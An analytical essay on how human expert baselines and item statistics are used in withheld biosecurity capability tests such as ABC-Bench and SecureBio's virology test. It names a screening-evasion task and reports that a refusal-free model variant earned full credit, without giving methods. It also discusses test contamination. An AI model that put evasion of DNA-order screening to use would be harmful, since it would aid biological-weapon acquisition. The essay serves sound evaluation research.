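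Anthropic also sets a threshold of 0.80 for two long virology tasks that test whether a model can plan the complex steps towards acquiring a pathogen, but it gives no human score for them. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of these tasks, slightly below earlier models. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earn credit under the grading scheme. Experts often leave out steps they consider obvious, so a competent virologist might score below 0.80 for the same reason.

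### ABC-Bench

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, give much more detail about their human baseline. Their test, developed mainly at SecureBio, measures AI agents, which are models that can run software and carry out many steps by themselves. It has three tasks, each with up to ten variations:

- In Fragment Design, the agent divides a long DNA sequence into short pieces that a commercial supplier could make and a laboratory could join together.
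- In Screening Evasion, it designs pieces that would get past the checks suppliers use to detect dangerous orders. Liu and colleagues withhold the prompt for this task.
- In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes a program that makes a laboratory robot mix and heat the ingredients needed to join pieces of DNA.

A program grades the submissions and gives partial credit for each requirement met. The agents could write and run code on all three tasks and search the web on the last two.

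The human participants had a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. They also needed at least one year of laboratory experience with DNA and two years of programming in Python, and the researchers checked their résumés. They had up to five hours for each task and received $200 for each one they finished. The researchers enforced a ban on AI by using screenshots from the freelancing platform Upwork and comparing the submissions with AI-written answers.

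Liu and colleagues ran each of eight models ten times on every task. The table shows average scores, excluding refusals. The final row is calculated from the published standard errors and is only approximate for groups this small.

| | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 39% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 71% (refused at least half) | Refused over 90% | 93% |
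| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% (refused at least half) | Refused all | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% (refused at least half) | Refused all | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | Refused all | 73% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76% | 57% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| Experts' mean | 33% | 22% | 20% |
| Number of experts | 12 | 13 | 9 |
| 95% interval for the experts' mean | 7% to 59% | 7% to 37% | 0% to 41% |

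Liu and colleagues conclude that every model outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. For Screening Evasion, that conclusion is based on only four models, because the others refused all or nearly all of the task. Models did worst on this task, which has no published procedure. The researchers think this suggests that models are better at applying known methods than at inventing new ones.

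#### What the experts' average conceals

Liu and colleagues also published the percentage of experts that each model beat. By combining these percentages with the average scores, a reader can work out roughly how individual experts did on Fragment Design:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score but beat only 11 of the 12 experts, so one expert must also have had a perfect score.
2. Kimi K2.5 scored 75% and beat seven experts, while Qwen3.5 scored 76% and beat 11. Four experts must therefore have scored about 75%.
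3. The experts' mean of 33% means that their 12 scores add up to about 400 percentage points. The five experts above account for all of it (100 + 4 × 75 = 400).
4. The other seven experts must have scored zero or very close to it.

This pattern also fits the published standard error of 12 points. The median expert on Fragment Design therefore scored about zero, and almost any working submission would have beaten that score. The five successful experts averaged about 80%, higher than the scores of four of the eight models.

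The scores on Screening Evasion were similarly divided. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 39%, above the experts' mean of 22%, but it beat only seven of the 13 experts. By the same kind of calculation, those seven averaged about 4% at most. On both tasks, the mean falls in a gap between people who largely succeeded and people who scored almost zero.

Averaging only the successful experts would overstate expert performance because it would leave out the failures. But the cause of the failures affects what the comparison means, since a biologist can understand how to divide a DNA sequence and still write a program that fails. Liu and colleagues found mistakes in both biology and programming. They had to correct simple errors such as bad indentation before grading, which suggests that some participants never ran their final code.

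Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an expert would normally design DNA fragments by hand or with a dedicated web tool, and they recommend letting future participants work in their usual way. The present baseline supports the claim that models beat most of these biologists at writing biology software within five hours, but it is weaker evidence that models are better at designing DNA.

#### The laboratory check

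The researchers also checked whether success on the robot task carried over to a real laboratory. They used OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which is not one of the eight models in the table. A human assistant gave the model the instructions for a commercial DNA assembly kit, photographs of the robot's deck, the starting DNA concentrations and the positions of the ingredients. The model then calculated the volumes and wrote the program. If the program failed to load, the assistant passed on the error message and asked for a correction, but made no other changes.

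All three experiments worked. The researchers put the assembled DNA into bacteria, sequenced it and found it was correct. The model did better in these experiments than in the simulated version of the task. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model didn't always test its programs thoroughly in simulation, whereas in the experiments the assistant returned error messages until the program loaded.

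The three successes in a row are good evidence that the model could write programs that work on a real machine, but they leave considerable uncertainty about how often. A model that succeeds only 40% of the time would still get three in a row about 6% of the time. The experiment used control DNA supplied with the kit, so it did not test a sequence the model had designed. No human attempted the same experiment for comparison, and the other two ABC-Bench tasks had no laboratory check.

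Anthropic doubts that scores on a related SecureBio test of screening evasion reflect real ability, because the automatic grading may reject designs that would work and accept some that would not produce a functional virus. It plans to stop using the test. SecureBio gave GPT-6 Astra a harder version, Advanced Screening Evasion. According to OpenAI, a version of the model trained not to refuse produced the first response to receive full credit, but SecureBio's expert reviewers were unsure whether the method would be practical. OpenAI gives no human score for this test either.

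### How many experts are enough

A baseline from a small group can differ a lot from the average of all similar experts. The usual 95% confidence interval for a mean extends on either side by

t × s / √n

Here n is the number of experts and s is the standard deviation of their scores, a measure of how widely they vary. The multiplier t is about 2 for large groups and higher for small ones. Suppose 12 experts average 40% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Then t is 2.2, and the margin is 2.2 × 15 / √12, or about 9.5 points. The average for all similar experts could plausibly be from about 30% to 50%.

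The table shows the margin for groups of different sizes, assuming the same standard deviation.

| Number of experts | Margin on either side of the mean |
|---|---|
| 5 | 18.6 points |
| 9 | 11.5 points |
| 12 | 9.5 points |
| 19 | 7.2 points |
| 36 | 5.1 points |
| 57 | 4.0 points |

Expert scores on ABC-Bench's Fragment Design varied far more than this, with a standard deviation of about 42 points, so their mean has a margin of error of about 26 points. Most of the models still score clearly above that interval. The comparison is less certain on the robot task, where Claude Sonnet 4's lead of 31 points over the experts is less than twice its standard error after including the variation in the model's own scores.

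An 80th percentile is harder to estimate than a mean because it depends mostly on the few best experts. If scores follow a bell curve, its margin of error is about 1.4 times as large as the mean's. OpenAI's threshold of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench comes from 12 experts, and a group of that size has a 7% chance of including nobody from the top fifth of the profession.

OpenAI doesn't publish the standard deviations for its expert groups. If the ProtocolQA scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 80th percentile of 19 experts would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points. GPT-6 Astra's adjusted score of 45.4% is less than nine points below the 54% threshold. So the model might have passed this test, the only one of the four it did not pass after adjustment for refusals, if the baseline had come from another 19 scientists.

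Small groups of experts can also make a question look too hard for humans when some experts could solve it. Anthropic gave each question in BioMysteryBench, a public test of biological data analysis, to up to five experts. None of them solved 23 of the 99 questions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*. Claude Mythos Preview had a success rate of about 30% on those 23 questions. This may not be superhuman performance, because five experts would all fail about a third of the time on a question that one in five qualified experts could solve. The Decoder notes that a larger or different group might have solved some of the 23.

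The human-run exercises in the system cards involve even fewer people. In June, Anthropic asked pairs of one biologist and one AI specialist to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease with Mythos 5's help. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the teams with a plant disease specialist did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The change of model might explain the different result, but with only five or six teams each time, differences between individual biologists could easily explain it instead.

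Anthropic also asked the graders in June how long the work would have taken without AI. They estimated 40 to 95 working days, compared with the 16 hours the teams had. For a later exercise with Mythos 5.2, the graders estimated 15 working days, as quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Both estimates are informed guesses, since nobody measured a human baseline, and they can't be compared directly because the tasks were different.

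### Recruitment, pay and time

Testing more people makes a baseline more precise, but it doesn't correct bias from how the test maker chose or treated them. For example, testing a thousand experts who were tired and had the wrong tools would produce a precise baseline that was too low.

The meaning of "expert" varies widely between these tests. OpenAI's ProtocolQA required a PhD and just over a year of laboratory work. Dyno's participants came from the top of a specialised job market. Liu and colleagues write that "expert" has no agreed definition and that different groups would get different scores. Their own requirements may have favoured people adequate at both biology and programming over people outstanding at one. Outside readers need to know each test's requirements, which is one reason for reporting standards such as the one McCaslin and colleagues proposed.

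Pay affects both who takes part and how hard they try. Liu and colleagues paid $200, or $40 an hour for someone who used all five hours. Many senior biologists could probably earn more as consultants, so the offer may have attracted less experienced people. Participants had to make a "reasonable effort" to get paid but apparently got no bonus for a correct answer, so they had little financial reason to spend the last hour checking a program. Job applicants would have a much stronger reason to check their work.

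Time limits can also lower scores. The ABC-Bench participants spent 175 hours on 34 graded submissions and two incomplete ones, an average of nearly five hours each. Many must have been close to the limit, and some might have found their mistakes with another hour. Liu and colleagues also suspect that feedback after the first task would have helped, because participants could have spent less time on background research and more on checking. The agents also got no feedback from the graders between runs, but they could test their code far faster than a person could.

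All of these conditions can push a baseline below what capable experts would achieve in their normal work, which makes the model look better by comparison. For example, suppose well-paid specialists with their usual tools would score 50% on a test, but a hurried group scores 30%. A model that scores 40% would appear to have passed expert level even though it is worse than the specialists. A developer that used the lower figure might conclude too early that the model can replace scarce expertise.

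A developer might accept this bias as a precaution, since missing a dangerous ability could be much worse than a false alarm. But Anthropic's additional safeguards for Fable 5 restrict frontier biology research, including legitimate work, and a low threshold could lead a developer to impose such restrictions without good reason.

A low baseline can be appropriate for a narrower question. A criminal group is more likely to recruit an ordinary biologist than one of the best in the world, and that biologist might be rushed and poorly equipped. If a test maker wants to know whether a model is more useful than such a person, a typical freelancer working for five hours may be a fair comparison. The test maker then has to report the result as a comparison with that kind of freelancer, not with experts in general.

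Publishing each expert's anonymous score would help readers judge which comparison a baseline supports. For ABC-Bench's Fragment Design, that would be only 12 scores.

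## Item difficulty and discrimination

Expert scores, whether averaged or published individually, treat all the questions in a test alike. In item analysis, the test maker works out how many people got each question right and whether those people also did well on the rest of the test. This helps to show why expert scores are low. The best experts should do better than the others on a question that is hard but sound, but they may have no advantage on a faulty one.

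### Classical item statistics

Classical test theory, the older and simpler approach to item analysis, defines an item's difficulty as the proportion of test-takers who get it right, so a higher number means an easier question. Writers of student tests usually avoid extremes. *Assessing Student Ability to Select an Algorithmic Paradigm* (2026), which describes a computer science test, treats a difficulty of 0.2 to 0.8 as ideal. *Assessing student learning in quantum computing* (2026) prefers 0.3 to 0.9 but allows harder questions if guessing rarely works. The virologists' average of 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test is low by these standards, but guesses on its multiple-response questions succeed only a few percent of the time, which still leaves a gap between guessers' scores and experts' scores.

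Discrimination measures how well an item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. One common version, which *Learning More from Less* (2026) applies to AI models, is

D = p(high) − p(low)

Here p(high) is the share of the top 27% of scorers who got the item right, and p(low) is the same share for the bottom 27%. If 100 people take a test, and 21 of the top 27 and 3 of the bottom 27 get the item right, D is 0.78 − 0.11 = 0.67.

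Discrimination can also be measured as the correlation between people's results on one question (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and their total on all the other questions. The quantum computing researchers aim for a correlation of at least 0.2 and prefer 0.3 or more. They note that very easy and very hard questions tend to discriminate less, since almost everyone gets the same result. A test on which experts average 22% may therefore have many weakly discriminating questions even if its answer key has no errors.

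A reliability coefficient summarises how well the questions work together. For questions marked right or wrong, the usual one is KR-20, short for Kuder–Richardson formula 20:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / σ²)

K is the number of questions, pⱼ is the share of people who got question j right, and σ² is the variance in the number of questions each person got right. If success on one question were unrelated to success on another, σ² would equal the sum in the formula and KR-20 would be zero. When the same people tend to get many questions right, total scores spread out and KR-20 rises towards 1. The computer science study uses a more general version, Cronbach's alpha, and treats 0.7 as satisfactory and anything above 0.8 as good.

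The KR-20 formula assumes that everyone answered the same questions. SecureBio gave each virologist a different subset, so it could not apply the formula directly to their answers, but it could do so for AI models that took the whole test.

### The two-parameter model

Item response theory is a more elaborate approach that puts people and questions on one scale. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a test-taker with ability θ answers an item correctly is

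P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

An item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a test-taker is as likely to succeed as to fail. Its discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of success rises around that point. Because ability has no natural unit, analysts usually choose a scale that puts the average test-taker near 0 and most others between about −2 and 2.

Suppose two questions both have b = 1. If the first has a = 1.5, the chance of a correct answer rises from 18% for a test-taker at θ = 0 to 82% for one at θ = 2. If the second has a = 0.3, the chance rises only from 43% to 57%. A correct answer to the second question is therefore much weaker evidence of ability.

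Whole tests can differ in the same way and still have the same average score. In the invented example below, each test has 100 identical questions, half of the experts are at θ = 0, and half are at θ = 2.

| | Steep test (a = 1.5, b = 2.25) | Flat test (a = 0.3, b = 5.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the weaker experts | 3% | 17% |
| Score of the stronger experts | 41% | 27% |
| Average expert score | 22% | 22% |
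| Standard deviation of expert scores | 19 points | 6.5 points |
| KR-20 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Score of an AI system at θ = 4 | 93% | 40% |

The AI system is as far above the stronger experts as they are above the weaker ones. It gets nearly full marks on the steep test, but its score of 40% on the flat test looks like a modest lead. A developer using the flat test could badly underestimate the system's ability.

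A reader could distinguish these two tests by the standard deviation of the experts' scores, which contains no information about any question. If everyone took the same test, the number of questions, the average score and the standard deviation are enough to calculate a minimum value for KR-20. OpenAI could therefore give outsiders a rough idea of TroubleshootingBench's reliability by also publishing the standard deviation.

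Reliability can be low even when the questions are good. If all the experts had the same ability, their scores would differ only by luck, and KR-20 would be close to zero even on the steep test. A test maker can reduce this problem by including people with a wider range of knowledge, such as graduate students and biologists from neighbouring fields.

### Negative discrimination and wrong answer keys

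Sometimes the people who do best on the rest of a test do worst on a particular question, often because the answer key is wrong. Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is B but the key lists C. Most strong test-takers choose B, and only 5% choose C. Weak test-takers guess, and 25% of them choose C. The grader then credits more of the weak test-takers than the strong ones, so D is −0.20.

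Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, give a mathematical argument for suspecting questions that correlate negatively with the total score. If the total score captures everything the results show about a test-taker's ability, the chance of success must rise with ability on every question. Results on each question should then correlate positively with the total. If the correlation is negative, either chance has distorted the estimate or the question doesn't fit with the others.

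Besides a wrong key, the misfit can come from faulty grading, ambiguous wording or a question that tests an unrelated skill, as Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) note in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*. A sound question can show the same misfit if it covers a specialism that few of the best all-round test-takers know.

Multiple-response scoring makes a wrong key harder to detect. Suppose a question has five statements and the key is wrong about one of them. A test-taker gets credit only by making the same mistake and judging the other four correctly. The table compares two experts whose judgements are independent across statements: a strong one, who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, and a weak one, who does so 60% of the time.

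| | Strong expert | Weak expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key correct | 59% | 8% | 51 points |
| Key wrong about one statement | 7% | 5% | 1 point |

On tests like SecureBio's, a faulty question's discrimination falls close to zero but does not turn negative, so its statistics look just like those of a sound question that is too hard for everybody. Very hard questions with near-zero discrimination on these tests therefore deserve as much suspicion as questions with negative discrimination on an ordinary multiple-choice test.

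Comparing the answers marked wrong helps to show whether a question has a faulty key or is too hard. If the key is at fault, most strong experts will give the same response, which differs from the key by one statement. If the question is too hard, their responses will usually be scattered. The quantum computing researchers use a similar check, plotting how often students at each level choose each wrong option. The maker of a withheld test could publish the number of questions on which the top scorers' most common response differs from the key, without describing any of the questions.

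Tests of these methods have mostly been encouraging. Truong and colleagues picked out the 50 questions with the most suspicious statistics in each of nine public tests and asked reviewers, including doctors and a psychologist, to examine them. On the test where the method worked best, 84% of the 50 had real flaws, but no single statistic flagged every bad question. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used a method that favours highly discriminating questions to choose sets of 100 from MMLU, a public test covering 57 subjects. Those sets contained an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.75 in random sets.

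*BenchBench* (2026) is less conclusive. For tests written by AI models, it compares the share of each model's questions that had negative discrimination with the share in which human reviewers found fatal flaws. The correlation was 0.40, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to 1.00. The reviewers found only five fatally flawed questions among 146, so the comparison was unlikely to show whether the two rates are related.

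Item statistics are best used to decide which questions an expert should check again. *BioEVAL* (2026) tested 21 models and sent the questions that nearly every model got wrong back to experts, because the cause could be real difficulty, unclear wording or an incorrect answer key.

### Item analysis of open tests

OpenEval is a large collection of item-level results, with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 AI models to over 160,000 questions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*.

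Jiang and colleagues used it to compare MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a later version whose makers added more wrong options and expert review to make it harder and less noisy. They analysed 567 MMLU questions with results from 66 models released before November 2023, and 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with results from 72 models released after June 2024. A smaller proportion of the MMLU-Pro questions had low discrimination, which suggests the makers' changes worked. But many MMLU-Pro questions were already very easy for the newer models, and some discriminated poorly despite the expert review.

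Individual questions in MMLU varied widely in how well they tracked models' overall performance. On one question, the correlation with the rest of the test was 0.84, and models' success rose with their overall score. On two others, the correlation was close to zero or negative, and some models that were strong overall did worse than weaker ones. The test's average score does not show this variation.

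Different models took the two tests, which makes the results harder to compare. When Jiang and colleagues compared questions of similar difficulty, MMLU-Pro kept its advantage in most difficulty bands, but they acknowledge that differences between the groups of models could still explain part of it.

Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of expert-level questions in many subjects, is closer to the withheld tests in difficulty. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) analyses 29 models' results on its text-only multiple-choice questions. The models averaged about 17%, yet their scores were highly reliable. The average correlation between a question and the rest of the test was 0.30, and split-half reliability, which compares scores on two halves of the test, was 0.96.

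Part of that reliability comes from the choice of models, which ranged from small open-weight ones to the strongest commercial systems available to the researchers. Such a varied group is easy to rank. A panel of virologists is probably much more uniform, so the same questions might separate its members poorly.

For 85 of the original 513 questions, none of the 29 models gave the correct answer. Sharma and colleagues had to drop these questions because a question that every model gets wrong provides no information about discrimination. They call the questions extremely difficult, but item statistics cannot show whether these results reflect difficulty or a wrong answer key.

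The way the makers chose the questions increases that worry, because they kept questions that the AI models of the time could not reliably answer. A question with a wrong key passes this filter easily, since a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. SecureBio's practice of removing questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web has a similar side effect. Searchers who find the right answer to a question with a wrong key get no credit, so the question stays in the test.

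The 18 engineering questions had the highest median difficulty (b = 1.65) but the lowest median discrimination (a = 0.77). Computer science questions were much easier (b = 0.10) and separated models far better (a = 2.63). The engineering questions may be sound, but a reviewer with limited time might sensibly check them first.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how precise the test is for models of different ability. In the two-parameter model, the information that a question provides about a test-taker is

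I = a² × P × (1 − P)

A question provides the most information about a test-taker who has an even chance of answering it correctly. At that point, a question with a = 1.5 provides 25 times as much information as one with a = 0.3. The researchers added up the information from all 428 remaining questions and found that precision was highest for middling models. It fell sharply above θ = 0, a range that included only the two or three strongest models, which matter most for safety decisions.

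*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the results of 29 models on 1,273 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, a public test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Discrimination varied more between questions on WMDP-Bio than on any of the other five safety tests in the paper, with a standard deviation nearly as large as the mean. The researchers interpret such variation as a sign that a few questions provide most of the information that separates models. A withheld test may have the same weakness, in which case a test of 300 questions could be about as informative as a well-chosen test of 50.

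### Too few test-takers

Item statistics depend on who took the test. A question with a difficulty (the proportion of people who answer correctly) of 0.20 among virologists might have a difficulty of 0.02 among chemists and 0.60 among specialists in the exact method. Item response theory is meant to estimate a question's properties independently of the group tested, but it can do so only if the same model fits the groups being compared and the analyst has a way to put them on one scale.

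Each estimate also needs many test-takers. The table shows roughly how uncertain a discrimination of 0.3, measured as a correlation, would be for groups of different sizes.

| Number of people who answered the question | Approximate 95% interval for a measured correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 12 | −0.33 to 0.75 |
| 36 | −0.03 to 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 to 0.36 |

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench had 12 experts, too few to distinguish a respectable discrimination value from a negative one. SecureBio had 36 virologists but gave each question only to those who claimed the relevant expertise, so there were even fewer answers per question.

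Studies that test people often have too few participants for stable item response estimates. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) had this problem in its pilot of a Python test and used classical statistics instead. The researchers kept eight questions with discriminations from 0.30 to 0.81, but three of these values were not statistically significant. The published figures imply that fewer than 20 people answered each question.

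Even a large study can provide few answers per question. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) recruited 246 people for a general reasoning test made at Meta and let them use AI. Each person got 20 of the test's 820 problems at random, so about six people got each problem. This design can estimate the group's overall performance, but it is nearly useless for judging individual problems.

SecureBio could estimate statistics for groups of questions, such as all those on one laboratory method or all those with the same number of statements. For each group, it could report how much better the stronger virologists did than the weaker ones. These statistics would be less detailed than those for single questions, but much less noisy.

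Another remedy is to use AI models as the test-takers. They are cheap to test and can answer every question, but few are truly different from one another. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out that repeating a question to one model reduces the noise in its result but does not add another test-taker. Truong and colleagues note in *Fantastic Bugs* that human exams often have thousands of test-takers, whereas AI tests often have fewer than 100 models, many with similar training data and designs. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Reflection AI's comparison of SecureBio's tests covered 13 models.

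The estimates for Humanity's Last Exam were based on only 29 models, which made some of them unreliable. Between 14% and 26% of the questions, depending on the calculation's random starting point, had an estimated discrimination above 5 because they separated this small group of models almost perfectly. Sharma and colleagues capped these values at 5. They found that the exact values for individual questions shifted between runs, but the broad patterns held.

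Jiang and colleagues found that item statistics were more stable on MMLU-Pro. They repeatedly drew 72 models at random from a pool of 122 and recalculated the classical statistics. The new values correlated with the original ones at 0.99 for difficulty and 0.97 for discrimination. But the pool included the original 72 models, so the comparison was not fully independent.

Statistics also go out of date as models improve. Hofmann and colleagues explain that if no existing model can answer a group of questions, an analyst has to treat them all as equally hard. When a better model arrives, the analyst can't use the old statistics to tell which of those questions should be hard for it.

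### From AI answers to human experts

AI models and people can find a question hard for different reasons. If SecureBio tested 80 models and found that its virology questions discriminated well among them, that would not show that the same questions separate good virologists from mediocre ones.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found one such reason in the results of 1,348 models on a reasoning test. On a set of questions about navigation, the models' successes and failures separated the 145 questions whose correct answer was "No" from the 105 whose correct answer was "Yes". Some models did relatively well on one group and some on the other. In a separate experiment, this kind of pattern was stronger when the researchers scored the models' choice of label, such as A or B, than when they scored the text of the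 options.

Such habits can greatly affect a model's rank. Two models differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761, but they moved hundreds of places in opposite directions when Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of which answer was correct. A question could therefore have high discrimination because it separates models that prefer "No" from those that don't. Jiang and colleagues found a similar case in OpenEval, where the questions in a test of basic deduction fell into groups according to the animal named in the answer. This suggests that some models were partly relying on ideas about which animals are frightening.

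Item statistics may carry over only partly when a test is translated. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 models the same mathematics questions in 11 languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the questions ranked the same in every language, agreement between languages was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination.

If discrimination changes this much when the same models answer the same questions in another language, it may change even more between models and people. Dhar and colleagues did not test people, so this is only indirect evidence. A developer or test maker with expert results could directly compare which questions the experts and the models most often got wrong. A strong correlation would make it more reasonable to use AI results to fill gaps in the human data.

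Item statistics based on AI answers are still useful for finding some errors. If every strong model gives the same answer to a question and that answer differs from the key, a reviewer should check whether the key is wrong or the models share a mistake, regardless of how virologists would have answered.

### How secure exams report on their questions

Admissions and professional licensing exams have long had to keep their questions secret while convincing outsiders that the scores are meaningful. Hardy and colleagues note that makers of high-stakes human tests usually review questions extensively and analyse pilot data, and remove most bad questions before using them. Some exams collect pilot data during real sittings. The LSAT, the US law school admission test, includes an unscored section that lets the organisers try new questions on people who have a strong reason to do well.

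Exam boards publish technical reports, which typically describe who took the test, how scores were distributed and how reliable they were. The technical manual for the ACT, a US admissions test, has listed the number of questions in each band of difficulty, along with their average discrimination. A reader can learn from such a table that a test has few very hard questions, for example, without seeing any of the questions.

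These reports usually also give the standard error of measurement, which is how far a person's score would typically vary if they could retake equivalent tests without learning anything:

Standard error = σ × √(1 − reliability)

It is about four points on both invented tests above. That is small compared with the 38-point gap between the stronger and weaker experts on the steep test, but large compared with the 10-point gap on the flat one.

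The makers of dangerous capability tests can copy this style of reporting more easily than they can gather the evidence it requires. Large numbers of motivated people pay to take an admissions exam. SecureBio has to find and pay scarce specialists, and showing hazardous questions to thousands of people would defeat the purpose of withholding them. A sensible technical report for such a test would give fewer statistics, with wider margins of error, and state how many experts answered each group of questions.

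### The dispute over releasing item-level data

No maker of a withheld dangerous capability test appears to have published a set of item statistics. The published results for SecureBio's tests consist mainly of averages, medians and comparisons with individual experts, and OpenAI's system card gives overall scores and thresholds. Developers and government institutes publish many reports, so an isolated table may exist. ABC-Bench probably comes closest, because it gives an average expert score for each task. But its tasks are much broader than ordinary test questions, and an average measures only difficulty, not discrimination.

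Jiang and colleagues argue that AI evaluators should release item-level data by default, including the questions, testing conditions, models' responses and scores. Their main reason is that many faults don't show up in an overall score, so a flawed test can influence policy for years without anyone noticing. They also point out that evaluators already produce these data whenever they run a test, but usually discard them.

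Jiang and colleagues answer two objections to release. The first is that it would worsen contamination. They respond that developers can filter known test questions out of their training data, and that outsiders can use detailed results to investigate suspected cheating. This works only if developers want to filter, or if outsiders can catch those who don't, and the leaks described earlier suggest that neither is guaranteed. The second objection is that release would create extra work for evaluators. Jiang and colleagues think shared formats and software can keep this manageable.

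Jiang and colleagues call for release only where it is legal and ethical, which allows exceptions. Two of the safeguards they suggest, withholding some questions and delaying the release of others, address only contamination, not hazardous content. On a hazardous test, a model's correct response could be even more dangerous to publish than the question. For the most hazardous tests, the realistic options are different ways of publishing numbers or of giving a few people access to the questions and responses.

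| What the test maker releases | What readers could check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, key and responses | Almost everything | Reveals hazardous content and invites contamination |
| The same material, to vetted researchers only | Almost everything, but only for those researchers | The public has to trust the researchers, and material may leak |
| Each test-taker's result on each question, unlabelled and in random order | Reliability, discrimination and questions nobody solved | A developer might work out which question is which |
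| A table counting questions by difficulty and discrimination | Whether the hard questions separate strong experts from weak ones | Readers cannot check the calculations |
| Reliability and the spread of scores | Whether the whole test separates experts | Weak groups of questions stay hidden |

Removing the labels offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose a developer has the questions, can grade its own models' answers, and finds ten of those models in the published results. Ten right-or-wrong results can form 1,024 different patterns, so many questions in a 300-question test would have a unique pattern. The developer could use these patterns to identify the questions and then see how rival models did on each one. A test maker can avoid this by publishing only the human experts' results, which the developer can't match to anything it already has.

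A table of counts is safer and would still help readers judge the most important question about a low expert average, which is whether it reflects real difficulty or faulty questions. The table has to show difficulty and discrimination together. If a test maker reported only that 90 questions were very hard and that 90 had almost no discrimination, readers would not know whether these were the same questions. If they were, faulty questions might explain much of the low average, but if most of the very hard questions separated the best experts from the rest, the low average would be better evidence of real difficulty.

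The test maker could add an example question with its statistics, like the made-up one from McCaslin and colleagues. Reed and colleagues argue that one example would preserve many of the benefits of secrecy while giving outsiders valuable insight. They use the case of a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. The report does not make clear whether the questions mostly require a model to retrieve facts or do something harder. The statistics matter because a test maker will naturally want to show one of its best questions.

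Patel and colleagues published 615 problems from their reasoning test, with the difficulty and discrimination of each, and kept another 205 private as a holdout set. This compromise could suit less hazardous subjects. A virology test could work this way if its public part covered routine laboratory methods. Readers would then need evidence that the private questions resemble the public ones, such as the spread of difficulty in each set.

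## Answer checking and agreement between experts

Item statistics can identify a question that may be flawed, but only someone who knows the subject can judge whether its answer is wrong. The maker of a withheld test therefore needs to tell outsiders how specialists checked the answers and how often they agreed.

### How SecureBio made the virology test

SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged almost six years. Sixty-eight of them together contributed more than 500 questions for the Virology Capabilities Test, based on problems from their own laboratories. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question under double-blind conditions. SecureBio also tried the questions on non-experts, removed those they could answer by searching the web, and kept 322.

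Drawing questions from real laboratory work makes them less likely to test textbook trivia. Reviewers can catch ambiguous wording and answers that are true only in the writer's own laboratory, and anonymity makes it easier to reject a question from a famous colleague. The search test makes it more likely that a good score requires more than looking up answers.

However, double-blind review only hides names, and SecureBio doesn't say in its announcement whether reviewers tried each question before they saw the proposed answer. The virologists' later average of 22.1% suggests that most of the key did not come from independent agreement. If three experts each had an independent 22% chance of matching the key, all three would match it on only about 1% of questions. More likely, the reviewers read a proposed answer and then accepted or edited it. That can work well, since it is easier to check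 a diagnosis than to make one, but a reviewer may accept a plausible answer too readily.

*HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI models make decisions that suit a particular character, shows how to avoid this problem. Three experts who had not helped to write the test answered 176 of its multiple-choice questions with the key hidden. All three chose the keyed answer on 157 questions, and two chose it on the other 19. A fourth expert examined those 19 and upheld the key on all of them. SecureBio's expert baseline is in effect a similar check, with far less agreement. But HEART-Bench's experts only had to pick one option out of four, which is much easier than selecting exactly the right statements out of as many as ten, as SecureBio's test requires.

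SecureBio's filtering also lowers human scores. Questions that a non-expert can answer with a search engine are mostly easy for experts too, so removing them leaves a harder set. If SecureBio removed 100 questions on which virologists would have averaged 70%, their average on all 422 questions would have been about 33%, compared with 22% on the 322 it kept. SecureBio doesn't say how many questions each step removed, so readers can't tell how many were too easy and how many had disputed answers.

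The same filter slightly raises the proportion of wrong keys, because nearly all the questions it removes have correct keys. If 5% of the submitted questions had wrong keys, and non-experts could answer a quarter of the rest, wrong keys would make up 6.6% of the final test.

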